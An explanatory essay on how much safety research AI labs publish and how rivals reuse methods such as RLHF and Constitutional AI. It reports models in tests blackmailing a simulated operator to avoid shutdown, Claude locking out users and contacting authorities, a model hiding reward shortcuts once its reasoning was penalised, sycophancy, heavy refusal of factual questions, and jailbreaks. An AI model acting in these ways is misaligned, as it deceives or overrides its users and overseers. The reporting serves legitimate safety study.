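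The count excludes papers on capability, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model cards, the documents in which labs describe a new model and how they tested it. Excluding model cards matters because a lab may report a new danger there first. For example, Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 model card that the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when it came across serious wrongdoing in tests.

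DeepSeek has published no safety research that meets the definition, but it releases its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, as well as copies of the models saved partway through training. Outside researchers can use both to study safety.

### How the definition changes the count

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on "safe AI development" from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It defined the term as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents. The count covered papers on the labs' websites and papers elsewhere whose first author worked at one of the labs, so it could miss a university paper to which a lab had contributed. An earlier version left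 out some relevant papers because of an error in the code.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Another 10 were about making models behave reliably in unusual situations, 9 were about tests for dangerous abilities, and the remaining 11 covered five other topics. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of several AIs interacting or on controlling an AI that might be misaligned.

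The largest group of published research covers training that also makes models more useful, which is surprising if labs hold back whatever would help their rivals. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this usefulness gives companies a reason to do the research, but it doesn't explain why they publish it. Perhaps companies do so much of it that they publish a good deal even if they keep back the best parts.

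Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers in three areas where they also did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do research. The first two were the safety of interacting AIs and building AIs that are safe by design, for example with a formal proof of how they will behave. The third was "model organisms", simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour that researchers can use to test safety methods. Progress in these areas may depend on governments, universities and charities, which aren't competing to develop AI.

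The labs appear to publish much more when safety research is defined more broadly. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) added Meta and Microsoft to the three labs, and they counted work on bias and on problems that appear after a product's release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they found 383 papers on safety and reliability from the five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, more than twice as many a month as Delaney and colleagues found.

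Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or the use of AI in medicine and finance. The companies have the best evidence about these risks, including records of conversations and reports of failures, but they also have commercial reasons to play the risks down.

Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers to estimate how much of each lab's output was about safety. The share had fallen clearly at Anthropic since 2023, but had risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's safety publications almost tripled between 2023 and 2025 by the Future of Life Institute's count, but their share could still have fallen if Anthropic's other output grew even faster. A commenter pointed out that Finke's program seemed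 to miss posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment site, so the real fall may be smaller.

The labs' own labels are not much help in distinguishing research that a rival could use from product launches. In November 2026, for example, the news page linked from OpenAI's *Safety* heading listed a cybersecurity model, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, and new protections for teenagers.

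### What the labs have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research but make sharing safety research more important. It also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

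This would be a much larger sacrifice than publishing a method, because OpenAI would give up its whole chance of winning. Suppose the accident risks and common loss are the same as in the earlier even race, and OpenAI's help would cut the rival's accident risk from 10% to 6%. By the publishing condition, a selfish developer would then gain by stepping aside only if its own chance of winning was below about 17%. A rival could meet the charter's condition while OpenAI's chance was well above that, so keeping the promise could be against OpenAI's own interest. OpenAI would also decide which rivals were safety-conscious enough to deserve its help.

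*Our principles*, a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), omits the promise. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the new principles don't mention it, but a rival would be unwise to count on the promise.

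OpenAI's public attitude to competition has also changed. In its charter, OpenAI worried that a competitive race would leave no time for precautions. By November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but also proposed shared safety standards.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had focused on releasing "a steady stream of safety-oriented research" of value to the whole field, and that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. This policy is close to the contract limited to safety knowledge that *Openness Norms in AGI Development* proposed, except that Anthropic adopted it without asking its rivals to do the same. It shares the contract's weakness, because Anthropic decides which methods count as safety.

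*On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, quotes or summarises several people who have worked at the leading labs. In late 2023, a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another senior researcher there later described a similar freedom to publish, though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

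Google DeepMind has reportedly become stricter about publishing research. According to an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, which the essay summarises, the lab introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff told the newspaper that the lab had grown especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

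Six months is a third of the critical period in Gan's calibration, so a delay of that length could make a published method much less useful to a rival. But the new rules had no clear effect on the number of safety papers. Google DeepMind published 11 in 2024, 9 in 2025 and 7 in the first five months of 2026. This dip and recovery would be consistent with rules that delayed papers without stopping them, though with so few papers it could easily be chance. The rules may also have applied mostly to capability research.

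None of these policies is binding, and labs have gone back on other voluntary commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger limits. Some of these labs now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A lab could attach the same condition to its publication policy.

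### What a rival could reuse

Some safety publications are much more useful to a competitor than others, which a simple count doesn't show. Several releases from 2025 and 2026 are only warnings. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to spot bad intentions. In March 2025, OpenAI warned that if developers penalise a model for expressing such intentions, it may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. A few months later, researchers from several labs jointly warned that readable reasoning could be lost.

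*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but this didn't mean that it took fewer of them. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise a model's written reasoning.

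A rival can act on this warning with little effort, by checking that none of its own penalties reach the model's reasoning, and it learns very little about how Google builds its models. The figures also make the warning more persuasive than a theoretical argument. But Google made the mistake despite knowing the danger, so a lab that reads the report also needs a way to detect the same mistake.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that competitors can run on their own models straight away. One AI model puts the model being tested through many invented situations, and a third model grades the results. A competitor may find that its model deceives users, but it still has to work out how to stop the deception.

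A dataset can be less useful to a rival if it describes one company's product. In 2025, Anthropic released a dataset of the values its model Claude expressed in real conversations. Another lab could use it for comparison, but would need its own users' conversations to learn anything about its own model. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies almost always publish data, code and model weights as part of a paper. Its count of papers therefore doesn't distinguish those that come with working software from those that only describe a result.

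In 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company, but it did not release the monitoring system. A powerful reasoning model reads each agent's full conversation, including its reasoning and actions, and alerts the company to anything that might go against the user's intentions or break security rules. A rival could copy this design, but would have to supply its own monitor and enough computing power to run it at maximum effort. Using it would add to any developer's costs, and one in a close race might prefer a cheaper monitor that missed more.

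*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, is the release that comes closest to a full method. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and found that the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

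Kutasov and colleagues also reported an approach that worked less well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Sharing this finding could keep a rival from relying on the same training, since a developer who looked only at the test score might conclude that it had worked.

A rival could follow the same approach by writing its own dilemmas, stories and constitution. It would still have to test whether the training worked on its newest model, which might respond differently from an older version of Claude. The approach targets a model's behaviour rather than its skills, so publishing it probably does little to help rivals build more capable models. But if customers prefer a model with good judgement, Anthropic may have given away a commercial advantage.

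Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence sets out what the lab thinks could go wrong and which lines of research might help. A competitor with a small safety team could use it to decide what to work on, or to avoid duplicating Google DeepMind's research, but would still have to develop most of the methods itself.

### The argument that labs hoard safety research

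*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a lab's decision to delay publishing important safety research for commercial gain. Some of the suggested motives were covered earlier, such as the wish to sell a safer product than anyone else. A lab might also expect stricter regulation and keep its methods secret so that it can comply before its competitors. The opposite strategy is to publish a method in the hope that regulators will require it. Which strategy is more profitable probably depends on whether the lab expects regulation to come anyway.

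A lab might also hide a method because it is too expensive to use. If the lab published it, critics could ask why the lab wasn't using it. But a competitor with more computing power might be able to use the method, so secrecy could do harm even if the lab that discovered it would never have used it.

Developers have reasons other than hoarding to leave work unpublished, and the essay does not claim that hoarding explains most of it. Writing a good paper takes time, and many improvements are too minor or too specific to interest other researchers. Some secrecy also makes people safer. If a lab has found a way around the safeguards of a model already on the market, publishing the details would help criminals. Some people also worry that training models on many descriptions of AIs misbehaving will make them more likely to misbehave.

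Most of the evidence comes from staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work. But Leo Gao, a researcher there, says it publishes most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort focused mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias. A rival might want that work too, but it has less to do with preventing a catastrophe.

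Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalls that several projects met resistance when they drew attention to existential risk. Gao hasn't felt such pressure but accepts that colleagues might have. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that getting approval had become harder over the years, particularly for work that described a problem without offering a solution.

If that is typical, labs may be holding back the wrong things. A warning about an unsolved problem reveals almost nothing that would help a competitor build more capable systems, so by the publishing condition it should be among the easiest kinds of safety knowledge to share. The obstacle is bad publicity for the lab that shares it, which has little to do with competition between labs. Still, these accounts are the memories of a handful of people, some of them anonymous. They are good evidence that labs withhold some safety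 research, but not of how much they withhold or how important it is.

The essay also draws a parallel with self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and others, people in the industry said safety knowledge gives their companies a competitive advantage, and worried that sharing crash data would reveal how their software worked. Airlines, by contrast, pool flight data, possibly because they mostly buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, whereas self-driving car companies are each trying to build the winning technology. AI labs are more like the car companies in this respect.

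### Replies to the argument

One commenter doubted that customers would reward a lab for keeping methods of preventing catastrophe to itself. Customers care whether a product makes mistakes, but each bears only a tiny part of the harm if it contributes to a global disaster. Labs would therefore have a commercial reason to hoard a method only if it also prevents everyday failures. The essay's author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic risks are hard to separate. For example, a model that secretly uses a customer's computing power for its own tasks costs the customer money and is also a sign of a more serious danger.

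The commenter agreed with that example but added that even a perfectly altruistic customer would have no reason to prefer secrecy. Sharing a method makes the whole world safer, so such a customer should reward a lab for sharing as well as for doing the research. This is a strong reply to the idea that labs hoard methods to advertise themselves as the least likely to end the world. It is weaker against the other motives, such as fear of bad publicity or the wish to be ready for new regulation.

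Another commenter suggested that labs would not want to publish research on scalable oversight by default, because it is so useful for improving capabilities. Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AIs on tasks too difficult for them to check unaided. But this research belongs to the largest group of papers that Delaney and colleagues found, those on human feedback. The labs were evidently willing to publish a fair amount of it up to mid-2024, though they may have become less willing as the race intensified.

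A third reply was that openness can hurt a lab. After Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests and had contacted the authorities about its users, news articles attacked the company. The commenter thought it sad that a lab suffered for publishing such research. Someone else replied that Anthropic had seemed to present reporting users as a feature, but the model card described it as one of the "concerning extremes" of the model's behaviour. A lab that finds the same fault in its own model and says nothing avoids the criticism and can still learn from Anthropic's report.

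A commenter on Finke's analysis said that leading labs rarely share work that would make the best models more capable, but that many are still good about publishing safety research, even when it is commercially useful. If so, Anthropic's 2023 policy is closer to normal practice than the worst accounts of hoarding imply.

### Signs of unpublished work

People outside a lab don't know how much safety research it has finished, so they can't calculate what share it publishes. Suppose one lab completes 25 projects in a year and another completes 100, and each publishes 20. They look equally open if you count publications, but the first has shared 80% of its work and the second only 20%. If both published 10 the following year, outsiders couldn't tell whether the labs had become more secretive or had done less research.

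The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't disclose them, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

In the survey, Z.ai, a Chinese company with no safety publications in the count, said it has an internal strategy for existential risk that it hasn't made public. It also said it keeps records of all staff prompts and model outputs for at least 30 days, searches them for unusual activity and monitors the models live. These answers are unverified, but they suggest that a company with no publications in the count can still be taking real precautions. Only five of the nine companies replied. Of the four that didn't, xAI has no safety publications, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have few or none.

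Unpublished research can still reach competitors. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This may help labs whose staff live in the same city and know each other, but the essay's author doubts that breakthroughs reach labs in China this way. Counts of published research would also miss this informal sharing.

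Outside assessors may eventually provide better evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They also work within an agreed scope, so they may not see research outside it.

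*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes auditors who could see all of a lab's safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify that the lab was sharing enough. They could report how many safety projects the lab had finished, how many it had published and how long it had waited to publish them, without describing the secret ones. They would also need to see some capability research, in case the lab had labeled safety methods as capability research.

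## How rivals have used published safety methods

The best-documented example of rivals using a published safety method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers worried about AI risk published an early version in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all training chatbots with it. It is much harder to tell whether the method also sped up the race between AI companies.

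### How human feedback became the basis for chatbots

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains why he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of everything a very capable AI does. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought human ratings were too expensive to use at all, so he wanted to show that the basic version worked and then improve on it.

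The first experiments taught simulated robots and Atari players simple behaviours. OpenAI then used the method to train language models to summarise text and, in 2022, to follow instructions in general. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learnt to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

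People preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where a model should use only the text it has been given, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

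The same training therefore made the model more truthful and much more attractive to customers, but not more knowledgeable. At first it lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

In *What just happened?*, an August 2026 essay, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, describes how both companies went on to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to build chatbots. ChatGPT drew on InstructGPT and on an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Sparrow was important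 for the later Gemini models. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had doubted that RLHF would work, but concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Many of Anthropic's early staff also came from OpenAI, so both rivals employed people who knew the method first-hand. The rivals might have adopted it even if OpenAI had published nothing. The case is good evidence that safety methods spread between competitors, but weaker evidence that they spread through papers.

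### The dispute over whether it sped up the race

Christiano still defends the work. He argues that human feedback mattered little to profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could easily use it and few people had noticed how good language models had become. He guesses that his work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

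Oliver Habryka, a critic who replied to Christiano, thought human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano was willing to accept this figure, which was 2% to 5% of AI investment as Habryka broadly defined it. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Human feedback would account for only part of either speedup.

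Much of the disagreement is about how much human feedback adds to imitation. Ngo cites the finding that people preferred the small InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, and describes GPT-3 as having already learnt to imitate good answers, but it had received no such training. The InstructGPT paper also has a better comparison, in which people preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only by imitation about 73% of the time.

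Google made a similar comparison in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the Gemini models. On questions about images, adding human feedback to imitation raised a model's score by 0.22 on Google's scale for comparing two models. Replacing the older Bard chatbot with Gemini raised the score on coding by 0.19. The tasks differ, but the gain from human feedback was clearly not trivial.

Christiano therefore probably understated how much human feedback improved the product. But ratings can't measure how many customers or investors would have avoided a chatbot trained by imitation alone. Ngo points to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says had no training on human feedback and gave "fairly unhinged" answers. One reply was that Microsoft had trained Bing badly, since earlier models without human feedback repeated themselves less than Bing did.

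### Training on written principles

Rivals' use of Constitutional AI, a way of training models on written principles, is better documented. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model a short list of principles and had it criticise and rewrite its own answers. An AI then judged which answers were less harmful, a job people had done before. The researchers wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and they wanted their assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them.

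Google says in the *Gemini* report that one of its methods was "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". It replaced Anthropic's principles with its own content policies, and a model used these to rewrite answers and choose between them. Google itself still had to list about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech and unfounded medical advice, and collect prompts likely to provoke each one.

DeepSeek reports using Anthropic's constitutional AI approach in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A program can check answers to mathematics problems but not to more open questions, so for those DeepSeek had the model vote on its own answers, guided by written principles. DeepSeek says this significantly improved the model's performance in subjective evaluations and describes such methods as a way to keep advancing general capabilities.

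DeepSeek, which had no papers in the Future of Life Institute's count, names both the method it took from a rival's safety research and the benefit it gained. This is unusually direct evidence of a capability leak. But DeepSeek doesn't say how large the gain was or which principles it used, so outsiders can't tell whether its model also became safer.

Google's report first appeared a year after Anthropic's paper, and DeepSeek's two years after, though both companies may have started using the method earlier. A method that spread this slowly could arrive too late to help in a race as short as the one in Gan's calibration.

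In other cases, rivals have similar safeguards but there is no evidence that one copied the other. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test, gave perfect scores to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both scores came entirely from filters that blocked the prompts before they reached the model. The companies could have developed these filters independently, since websites filtered harmful content long before chatbots existed.

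A company's better results on a rival's test are also weak evidence that it borrowed from that rival. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, reports that models became much better behaved during 2025 on tests with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, with progress at Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But Anthropic released Petri only in October 2025, so its release can't explain most of a trend that ran through the whole year.

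### How far safety and capability overlap

The history of human feedback suggests that some safety research is hard to separate from making better products. Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure the overlap in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They checked whether the models with higher capability scores also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that they were exact opposites.

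| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | An AI judge, designed to match human preferences, rates the model's answers highly | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | People prefer the model's answers to those of other models | 62% |
| Three jailbreak tests | The model resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| Weapons knowledge | The model knows little that would help someone cause mass harm | −81% to −88% |

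Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined overlapped heavily with capability tests. Tests of how well a model pleases people were almost indistinguishable from capability tests, which had an average correlation of 68% with one another. They warn that companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, uses ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to measure general capability. Ren and colleagues had used the same ratings to measure alignment, which shows how blurred the line between the two is. In *PropensityBench*, models that were more capable by this measure were barely any safer, with a correlation of about 10%.

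Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, also found no consistent link. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, those that did better on knowledge tests also did better on practical tasks (a correlation of 60%) but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −44% with safety). The correlation with safety weakened to −16% when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40 models, but the samples were too small to establish that the difference was real.

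*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a knowledge test, but this link almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for overall differences between models and between languages.

None of these correlations directly measures a capability leak. More capable models tend to know more about weapons, for example, but removing this knowledge wouldn't necessarily make a model less capable in other ways. To measure the leak, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a safety method, as Google did with human feedback.

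*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would support only safety research projects with a low enough correlation by Ren and colleagues' method. The cutoff would depend partly on how far off dangerous AI was, because a leak does less harm when there is more time. But a project could pass this test and still help a rival, or fail it and reveal nothing a rival could use.

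Years of published safety research evidently haven't brought all companies to the same standard, and the newer measurements show the differences more clearly than the older ones. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. After allowing for capability, the company accounted for about a third of the variation in the blackmail scenarios and more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 among models judged on their own behaviour.

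### The argument from uneven uptake

A safety method could even make a catastrophe more likely if only some labs adopt it, according to the 2026 essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). The essay assumes that labs with more capable AI improve it faster, that careful labs advance more slowly than reckless ones, and that reckless labs are more dangerous. It also assumes that, without a strong campaign for regulation, careful labs adopt more of outside researchers' safety methods than reckless labs do.

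Each new method would then slow the careful labs while the reckless ones carried on. As the reckless labs pulled ahead, they would attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research. The essay therefore recommends spending more on advocacy, so that governments make every lab meet the same standards. It argues that without such rules, weak safety research is less dangerous than strong safety research.

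A new safety method can raise the overall risk if it slows down a careful lab and a reckless rival ignores it. Suppose the two labs are equally likely to win, and only the winner can cause a catastrophe. The risk is 5% if the careful lab wins and 20% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 12.5%. If the method cuts the careful lab's risk to 3%, the overall risk still rises above 12.5% if the delay lowers that lab's chance of winning below about 44%. In Gan's contest, a delay of roughly three months would lower its chance that far.

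However, if the reckless lab used only enough of the method to cut its own risk from 20% to 16%, without slowing down, the careful lab could fall about 13 months behind before the overall risk rose. The argument also fails if either lab can cause a catastrophe without winning. In that case, the method cuts the combined risk from 24% to 22% even if only the careful lab uses it, as long as the reckless lab doesn't start taking more risk.

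The essay considers the possible objection that rivals might partly adopt safety methods, but argues that financial pressure would probably limit this. Two other possible objections are that investors and business customers might prefer safer labs, and that reckless labs might suffer failures that set them back. The essay's response is that investors don't seem to be pressing for stricter safety, businesses' concerns may have little to do with catastrophe, and a dangerous AI might hide its faults until it is too late.

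Another objection is that some safety methods take very little time. Training on human feedback spread to all the leading labs because it improved their products. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple and barely reduces capability. Its own technique adds synthetic text to existing training data and needs no new algorithm. The argument from uneven uptake is therefore strongest for methods that slow a lab down, such as long rounds of testing before release.

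Rinehart argues that competition pushes labs to build better alignment tools because they need these tools to release new models. But he excludes xAI from the progress he describes. This exception matters because a single reckless lab near the frontier could be enough to make uneven adoption of safety methods dangerous.

Careful labs would also probably stop using a safety method that made them fall far behind. Several leading labs have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and they might, for the same reason, abandon a safety method that slows them down. This would prevent reckless labs from pulling ahead, but only because the careful labs had started taking more risks.

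Some dangers would remain even if every rival adopted published safety methods. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give people, including those with bad intentions, finer control over what an AI does. It recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of this risk.

### What rivals would have found anyway

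A rival that openly credits a published method might still have discovered it soon without help. Christiano thinks that someone was bound to develop human feedback for language models, and that the OpenAI team he credits with building ChatGPT would have done so if necessary. Habryka replied that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have done it before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Ngo added that the people most likely to do it instead were also safety researchers, who gave the same excuse that someone else would do it. If they had all held back, the method might have taken much longer to appear.

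The chance that a rival would discover a method independently reduces both the benefit and the harm of publishing it. If a rival has a 75% chance of finding the method in time by itself, publishing makes a difference only 25% of the time, so the expected safety gain and the expected harm from the capability leak both shrink by three-quarters. A developer that would have gained from publishing still gains, but by less.

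Anyone who excuses a leak because others would have found the method anyway must also claim less credit for making rivals safer. Habryka complained that some people defended training AI with human feedback as inevitable while also saying that it might not have happened without them. Christiano answered that doing it early let researchers start sooner on better ways to supervise AI. Ngo objected that those better methods mostly never came.

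In a few cases, researchers did keep an idea quiet. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, more than a year before it became widely known. Janus didn't publicise it much for fear of speeding up AI. A commenter on Ngo's essay recalls that in early 2023 another research group discussed giving language models space to write out their thoughts, and also decided not to publish.

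Other researchers developed these ideas anyway, so keeping them quiet probably delayed them little, if at all. But both ideas made AI more capable, which many people were trying to do. Fewer people look for methods that only prevent accidents, so a rival might take much longer to find one independently. Publishing such a method could make more difference than publishing one with obvious commercial value, if rivals chose to use it.

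## Direct exchange between AI labs and the limits set by competition law

A lab that doesn't want to publish a safety method can still give it to a rival privately and set conditions on its use. Labs have built formal channels for such exchanges since 2023, but seem to have used them mostly to warn each other of dangers and much less to share safety methods.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

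The Frontier Model Forum now has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what the agreement should cover.

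Members can tell each other about weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks, and about attempts to steal or tamper with models. They can also report dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

A member that receives this information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including designing tests, improving safeguards and creating training data to fix a known safety gap. A lab can't impose this condition on readers of a published paper, so the capability leak should be smaller under the agreement than with publication. The agreement can't remove the leak completely, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model has a new ability can't forget this when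 planning capability research.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The protocols come closest to safety methods, but the Forum doesn't describe them. It says some of the information has improved safety and security at member companies, but gives no measurements. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could help either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. Another known use of the agreement is the exchange about Chinese competitors that Bloomberg Law reported.

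Private exchange is clearly better than publication for a collection of jailbreaks, because attackers could use a published one. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, suggests that legal and communications staff might let researchers share work on existential risk with other labs even when they wouldn't let them publish it, because bad publicity is less likely. The commenter also notes that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

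The Forum's main weakness is that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers are not members. Suppose seven labs are equally likely to win a race, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and six of the labs belong to the Forum. A member that shares a method with the other five gets five-sixths of the safety benefit of publishing it. The benefit is smaller if the outsider is the most reckless lab, which is plausible because a careless lab has less reason to join. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

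### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They accessed the models through the companies' developer APIs, and neither company shared model weights or training methods. Each company switched off some external safeguards, such as filters that would have blocked the tests, so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

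Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to comply with harmful requests, including simulated requests for help making drugs and planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. All models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

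OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. When tested on factual questions, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, and so made few false statements. OpenAI's models answered more questions but got more of them wrong. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's.

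It is hard to show that the tests made either company safer. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released that August, was less sycophantic, made things up less often and was harder to misuse. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so most of these improvements were probably already under way. Anthropic had used an early version of Petri on OpenAI's models before releasing the tool publicly in October. That release probably did more to spread a safety method than the tests did, although Anthropic had developed Petri for its own models too.

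The limits of this cooperation were obvious at the time. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, but that it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The companies were therefore trying to separate safety work from competition while using the same models for both.

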